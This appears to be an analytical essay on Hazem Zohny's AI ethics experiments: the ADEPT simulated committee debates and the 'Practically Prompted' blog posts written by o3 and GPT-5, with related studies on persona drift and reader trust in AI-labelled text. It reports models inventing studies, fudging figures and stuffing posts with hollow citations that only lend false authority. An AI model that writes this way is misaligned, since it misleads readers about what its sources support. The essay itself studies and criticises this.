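Running simulated debates many times can reveal that their outcomes depend on factors irrelevant to the moral question, such as speaking order. For a later study, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates between two or three models about who was to blame in everyday quarrels posted on Reddit. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most likely to conform.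 If Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round. With the order reversed, only about 40% did.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each experiment only once, and they warn that individual dilemmas could end differently on another run. They could average over 1,000 dilemmas, but Zohny had only one. Their percentages do not apply to ADEPT because they used models that do not reason before answering and gave them no ethical personas. ADEPT's secret ballot should also keep personas from copying each other's votes, although the personas read each other's arguments before voting.

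*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about calling any of this persuasion. It found that models revise their beliefs in response to arguments quite differently from people. It also found that they were easier to persuade as participants than as observers. In ADEPT, they all play participants.

### Whether the personas represent anyone

Zohny accepts that o3's own leanings may explain why both panels chose the same rule. Rule 2 was also an easy compromise, since it takes account of prognosis, deprivation and service to the NHS. A simple check would be to ask o3 the same question many times without a persona. If it usually picked rule 2, we could learn little about the six viewpoints from the two majorities.

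Other researchers have found that models do not always stay in role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) cites simulated political debates in which models with assigned political identities converged on left-leaning positions because of their training. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), an experiment in drafting constitutions, two of six model families could not keep up an adversarial persona called the Hegemon, which agreed with everybody instead. A persona that had collapsed like this would look the same in ADEPT's vote table as one persuaded by a good argument, so the consequentialist's convenient shift could have either explanation.

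Detailed instructions probably help. In pilot sessions for *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a bare instruction to adopt a deontological perspective tended to produce vague language, so the researchers wrote fuller characters, including a philosophy student who stresses worst cases. Zohny's persona files are similarly detailed. But a detailed character can still misrepresent the people it stands for, and in the Practical Ethics post he asks who should decide whether a persona is representative. He suggests peer review. This could work for the Kantian, because Kantians have published their arguments and could say whether o3 gets them right. It is harder for the nurse, because nurses disagree with one another and have no shared text that sets out their views on ventilators.

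Zohny lists other limitations. If the committee has no Indigenous health advocate, for example, certain injustices may never come up. A written debate also has no hierarchy or body language, though he is not sure this is a defect. The personas sometimes cited nonexistent studies and fudged numbers for quality-adjusted life years, a measure that weights extra years of life by the patient's health.

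The preprint itself contains a hollow citation, a reference to a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. It cites NHS England's *Community health services two-hour urgent community response standard* (2022) as NHS guidance on crisis standards, but that document is about community teams reaching people at home within two hours. Wilkinson and colleagues had reported in 2020 that British health officials apparently rejected a draft guideline on allocating intensive care and that no official NHS guidance followed.

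Zohny would like future personas to search the web and legal databases, bargain over new policies, and debate with a live ethicist or clinician. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), who cite ADEPT, describe in *KITA AI* a program that now does some of this. It can propose which groups a policy affects, look up background information online, and report unresolved disagreement as a finding. They warn that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models even when the personas have explicit instructions, and that nobody should treat the debates as a consultation with the population.

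The warning matters for ventilator allocation because the UK is still working out its policy. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommended a published UK-wide framework for allocating adult intensive care when a pandemic fills every bed. It also recommended comprehensive public engagement, and that professionals in healthcare, law and ethics help write the framework. ADEPT could help them find objections early, since a good objection is useful even if a model produced it. They would have no reason to give its votes any weight, because no real nurse or disabled person cast them.

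## Blog posts written by AI, and whether they are worth reading

*Practically Prompted* ran from June to August 2025 and was a much simpler trial than the simulated committee. Zohny wrote one prompt telling OpenAI's o3 to pick a recent, ethically rich news story and write a post of about 600 words on it in the style of the blog. He reused the prompt for every post, published the output unedited, and added a short commentary below. He told readers at the top that AI had written the post, whereas Koplin and Hatherley had not disclosed their use of AI until halfway through their 2022 post.

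Zohny wrote in his introduction to the series on Practical Ethics that he wanted to find out whether a model could do more than imitate the blog's style, which moral frameworks it would favour or neglect, and whether anybody wanted to read ethics written by an AI. He conceded that more elaborate prompts would produce better posts, but he kept them plain so that he could repeat them and track how the models improved. The posts therefore show roughly what an academic would get with almost no effort. The dire wolf trial, which used five detailed prompts, is a better guide to what the same academic could get with more effort.

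### The four posts

The first Practical Ethics post by o3 was about a laboratory test, developed in Coventry, that examines the womb lining to estimate a woman's risk of miscarriage before she conceives. It mainly argued that offering the test to women who have already lost pregnancies is very different from screening first-time parents, because most people who go for screening are healthy, so false alarms matter more. Treatments are also still experimental, so some women would learn of a risk they could do little about. Another concern in the post was that a test that detects a problem in the womb could encourage people to blame mothers for miscarriages. Zohny thought the topic was a strong choice and the coverage impressive for the length, but that the post didn't explore any of the issues in depth. He wished it had mentioned that a treatable physical cause might make some women blame themselves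 less. o3 produced the post in 55 seconds, most of which went on trying to keep to the word limit.

In *Practically Prompted #2* on Practical Ethics, o3 wrote about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments for companies that make models like o3. It argued that a voluntary code is defensible if the law already protects basic rights, the companies that sign are properly accountable, and the code does not crowd out democratic debate. It also warned that large companies would use their influence to soften the rules. The conditions seemed thoughtful and correct to Zohny, but he has no expertise in the area and could not tell how far they might be "sophisticated nonsense". He would have asked a human author for links to support them. He was better informed about the dispute after reading the post, but he called that a low bar.

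For Practical Ethics' *Practically Prompted #3* (2025), o3 chose to write about the age checks that Britain began enforcing on 25 July for pornography and other harmful material online. Downloads of VPNs, which let people avoid the checks by disguising their location, rose sharply within hours. o3 argued that the government would have to accept a law that mostly inconveniences people who obey it, or increase surveillance, for example by blocking VPNs. It recommended the least intrusive method that works, and a clause letting the law lapse if it had failed after a couple of years. Zohny said little about the argument because he was more interested in the references.

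The last post, *Practically prompted #4*, is about police plans to use live facial recognition around the Notting Hill Carnival, a huge street festival in London. The model wrote about whether the cameras were necessary, proportionate and fair to minorities. The Metropolitan Police had credited the technology with supporting more than 1,000 arrests. The model wrote that this figure does not show whether ordinary policing would have caught the same people, and that police can discriminate even with perfectly accurate software, through their choice of whom to put on the watchlist and where to point the cameras. Zohny found this analysis more incisive than the earlier ones. He wrote that none of the insights was new, but he was impressed that the model had fitted them into a short, cohesive article.

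### Which model wrote what

GPT-5 wrote the fourth post in its "Thinking" mode, although the institute's Practical Ethics summary of the series names only o3. Zohny explains in his commentary that OpenAI had withdrawn o3 from public use by then, so he switched to the newly released GPT-5. He admits he cannot tell whether the sharper analysis came from the new model, the topic or chance.

The series was meant to track progress, but this is hard to do because the story changed every time, even though the prompt stayed the same. Facial recognition at a carnival may be an easier subject than the governance of AI, since ethicists and regulators have argued about police cameras for years and there was plenty of good material to draw on. Zohny could have learned more by asking GPT-5 for several posts on each of the three earlier stories and comparing them with o3's. At about a minute per post, the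 writing would have taken less than a quarter of an hour.

### Whether the posts were accurate

According to the summary, the model "kept the facts straight". Zohny was more careful in his comments on the first three posts, writing that the reporting was accurate as far as he could tell. The first two posts contain mistakes he missed.

In the miscarriage post, o3 wrote that the researchers had drawn on more than 1,300 biopsies. *Stalling of the endometrial decidual reaction determines the recurrence risk of miscarriage* (Muter, Kong and colleagues, 2025) in fact reports 1,555 biopsies from 1,308 women. Both numbers appear in rounded form in a single sentence of the University of Warwick's press release for the study, *Womb lining problem identified as hidden cause of miscarriage*, so o3 probably mixed them up, but the error does not affect the argument.

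o3's omissions matter more. The women in the study had come to a specialist clinic after miscarriages or with fertility problems, so the results provide little evidence about healthy first-time parents. That is probably the best available reason not to screen them, and o3 did not give it. o3 did warn that the test might slide from diagnosis into screening, but the press release already quotes one of the test's senior developers as saying "we now have the tools to screen for the risk of preventable miscarriage". On blame, Muter and colleagues suggest that a miscarriage itself can disrupt the way the womb lining prepares for later pregnancies. A woman could reasonably see this as something that happened to her, which would support the view that Zohny thought was missing.

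The mistakes in the EU post are worse. o3 wrote that the European Commission had just released a draft code. The version released on 10 July was final, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists three earlier drafts. The error is partly excusable because the Commission and the member states still had to approve the text. But the drafting had finished four days before the post, which ends by urging ethicists to watch who writes the next draft.

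o3's post was also misleading about who drafted the code. It was framed around inviting industry to help write the rules and warned against "industry self-drafting", but thirteen independent experts developed the code, with input from more than 1,000 contributors, including AI companies and civil society organisations. Companies can have a lot of influence through a consultation, so the worry about capture is still reasonable, but the post needed to explain how capture would happen. Zohny was right to wonder whether civil society already had the governance board seats that o3 proposed for it, although being consulted is less than having a seat.

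o3 did better on enforcement. It called the arrangements hazy. *European Commission unveils AI Code of Practice* (2025), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, supports this for the first year, when regulators would not penalise signatories for failing to carry out every commitment immediately. From August 2026, though, the Commission could fine companies that broke the underlying law, whether or not they had signed. o3 wrote that companies that refuse to sign "merely" lose some legal certainty, and did not make clear that they would still have to follow the law.

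Finally, o3 wrote that the heads of Siemens and SAP both called Europe's patchwork of technology laws "toxic". In Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, only Roland Busch of Siemens uses the word, and only about the Data Act, which governs how companies handle data.

Someone who follows EU technology policy would have caught most of this in a few minutes. Zohny said he does not follow it, and he had the same problem in March, when Claude gave him policy advice he could not verify. The summary should have kept his honest hedge.

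### Good topics, tidy frameworks

The summary also praises the model's "news sense", since it kept finding morally important stories from the previous week rather than clickbait. All four topics suit this blog, but they are rather alike. Three are about regulating digital technology, three are set in Britain, and none is about war, poverty or animals. Four posts are too few to show that the models favour a narrow range of topics, and they may just have been matching the blog, but an editor who relied on them for topics should watch for this.

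Zohny blames the word limit for the lack of depth, and adds that even very good human writers would struggle to report a story, analyse it and answer objections in 600 words. This is true, but o3 made the task harder by giving the miscarriage post five headed topics, from insurers' interest in the data to the marketing of new drugs, when it could have picked two. Mentioning everything is as much a habit of these models as a result of the limit. Gemini had shown the same strength and weakness when writing about the dire wolves, with 17,000 words available.

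Another complaint in the summary is that the model tended to use neat three-part frameworks without explaining why they suited the case. This is fair for the EU post, which doesn't justify its three conditions, so readers can't tell whether there should be a fourth. It is less fair for the carnival post, because necessity and proportionality are standard tests in human rights law, and the post mentions that the UK's data protection regulator applies them to facial recognition.

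### Hollow citations

The third post has what Zohny calls "citation stuffing". In the original output, o3 cited two or three sources in its opening paragraph, from the *Financial Times* and the regulator Ofcom, then cited them again in paragraph after paragraph, including some with no clear connection to them. The clearest case is the paragraph of recommendations, where o3 proposed that lawmakers separate the goal of protecting children from the means, that officials publish records of how they use people's identity data, and that the law expire if it fails. o3 cited the news stories again here, although ideas like these would have come from academic or philosophical work.

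Zohny calls these references hollow because they are there only to lend authority. He thinks they are becoming a bigger problem than invented references, and they are harder to catch. A search usually exposes an invented source, but a hollow reference has a working link and often leads to a source on the right general subject, so the checker has to read it. Few people would do that for all 93 references in the dire wolf report.

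The prompt was partly at fault because it told o3 to link to the main story and "any key sources used". A model that has read only news stories has nothing else to cite. Zohny added an instruction that the sources in a paragraph must match its content, which seemed to help, though he was unsure how consistently it worked. In the fourth post, GPT-5 still relied on a couple of core sources and sometimes overstated their relevance.

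Telling the model that it may leave an argument without a reference might work better. Newspaper columnists and bloggers often argue without references, and readers accept this because they can see that the reasoning is the writer's own, though the summary counts it as a weakness that the ethical arguments "went unreferenced". A false reference is worse than none because it leads readers to think somebody has already checked the claim. People give false references too, as Zohny did with the NHS document in his ADEPT preprint.

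### Whether the author matters

In his last commentary, Zohny concludes that the main problem with all the posts is their lack of a distinct voice. Readers form a relationship with a writer who is witty, angry or sceptical and has a stake in the issue, while the model has "the dispassionate voice of a committee". A prompt could easily give it more personality, but he thinks no prompt could make readers believe it had ever been to Carnival.

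The post's dullness is the lesser problem, and plenty of bioethics written by people is dull too. It matters more that the model has never been to Carnival, because someone the police have stopped there knows things first-hand that a model can only take from other people's accounts. Still, much of the post does not depend on experience. Readers can see for themselves that arrests made with cameras do not prove the police needed the cameras, whoever points it out.

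*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the value of a text depends on more than its words. People who assert something in public stake some of their reputation on it. Others keep track of how often they are right, ask them what they meant, and watch them change their minds. We depend on this accountability because most of what we read is hard to check for ourselves, and nobody is accountable for a model's sentences in the same way. TsviBT argues that people should not post LLM-generated text containing surprising claims they have not checked, that anyone who has checked them thoroughly could write something better, and that text with nothing surprising in it is not worth posting.

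The usual reply is that we can check a lot of writing against the world without knowing anything about the writer. A computer-checked proof is worth reading even if a machine found it and wrote it up. This is right about proofs, but readers of an ethics post on the news can follow its reasoning on the page while having to trust its facts and the writer's judgement about what to leave out. In the EU post, the reasoning was decent but some of the facts were wrong.

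Some of the criticism does not apply to Zohny's series, because TsviBT objects mainly to sharing AI text as though a person had written it, and Zohny labelled his as AI-written. Anyone curious about what o3 could do also had a good reason to read one or two of the posts. The posts are more open to criticism as commentary on the news. The EU post made surprising claims in a field that Zohny did not know, and he published it anyway with a warning.

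The challenge is weakest where it assumes that anyone who has checked a text could easily write a better one. Checking is much quicker than writing, and many people who know a subject well never find the time to write about it for the public. An expert on EU law could have quickly corrected o3's post and put their name to it. Readers would then have had someone to trust and to question, which seems to matter more than who wrote the sentences. Having an expert sign the post would also have dealt with a possible conflict of interest that Zohny does not raise, since OpenAI, which made o3, is one of the companies the code is meant for. The post shows no sign of favouring these companies, but a human writer on OpenAI's payroll would have had to declare the interest.

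### How readers react to the label

Zohny wrote under the first post that clear evidence shows many people are highly averse to closely reading anything labelled "AI". Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that people feel this aversion mostly before they start reading.

The study closest to Zohny's case is Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch's *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026). They took 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column, and had GPT-4 answer them too, after showing it one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. They then split 642 people into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and preferred advice from an AI to advice from a human expert 27.4% of the time. The second read both answers with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases.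 The third read both without labels and found the AI's more useful in 53.7%.

The label therefore lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points among people who had read both answers. The much bigger rise, from 27% to 47%, is harder to interpret because the first group chose an adviser and the second judged two pieces of advice. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain some of the rise. In four dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract, which sounds a lot like Zohny's committee.

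People may also judge advice separately from its source. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read identical moral advice and were told it came from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. Those who followed the advice gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the advisor but found its advice more plausible. When the advice included an argument, its plausibility was rated 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the advisor, on a scale from 0 to 6. The comparison leaves out everyone who didn't follow the advice, so it may only mean that people need to find advice more convincing to accept it from a machine.

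*Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels affect how well people spot bad arguments. The study showed 505 people comments on news stories, half of them containing a logical fallacy, and told each person that the comments came from a human, an AI or some mixture, or told them nothing. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Fallacious ones averaged 3.35 out of 5 for logic when people thought a human had written them, but only 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. The human label made people more lenient, and they also read faster, while the AI label made little difference compared with no label. On this evidence, readers would probably have been more likely to notice a bad argument in one of Zohny's labelled posts than the same argument under a professor's name.

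In a larger experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Telling readers that an AI wrote the message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them.

All of these people had agreed to read what the researchers gave them, but a visitor to a blog can see "AI" and leave. None of the experiments measured whether people would come back for a second post, which is where a writer's voice probably matters most.

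### The public comments

Readers had discussed informed consent under the post on AI doctors, but the posts that showcase a model's own work have only four public comments. The one on the Practical Ethics dire wolf post is from somebody in the study-abroad business, who praises Gemini's clarity and sees parallels with education policy. The two on the EU post mostly restate it, and neither mentions that the code was no longer a draft. Zohny ended the first post in the series by asking readers whether they read it differently knowing that its author was not human, but nobody answered publicly.

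The comment on the carnival post is the only one that disagrees. Its writer calls the post "a facile representation" and complains that it keeps returning to false matches and data deletion while ignoring how a growing taste for expedient policing strengthens authoritarian arguments. The writer suspects that the model relied too heavily on recent news coverage. The complaint overstates how narrow the post is, since it also raises the question of whether the police needed the cameras at all. But the post does leave out the political effect, and this was avoidable. Two weeks earlier, o3's post on age checks had ended with the questions of who would control the new identity systems and how easily they could be put to other uses. The suspicion about news coverage is plausible and fits Zohny's remark about the narrow range of sources.

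This reader took an AI-written argument seriously enough to attack it and did not need an author to do so, but no reply follows. A person who had written the post might have defended the argument or conceded. Zohny was not really in a position to do either, because he had not written it.

Four comments are far too few to show whether readers want posts like these. Commenters are a small and unusual part of any readership, and the low number may have more to do with academic blogs than with AI. Zohny does not report how many people opened the posts, how long they stayed, or how either figure compared with those for human-written posts from the same summer.
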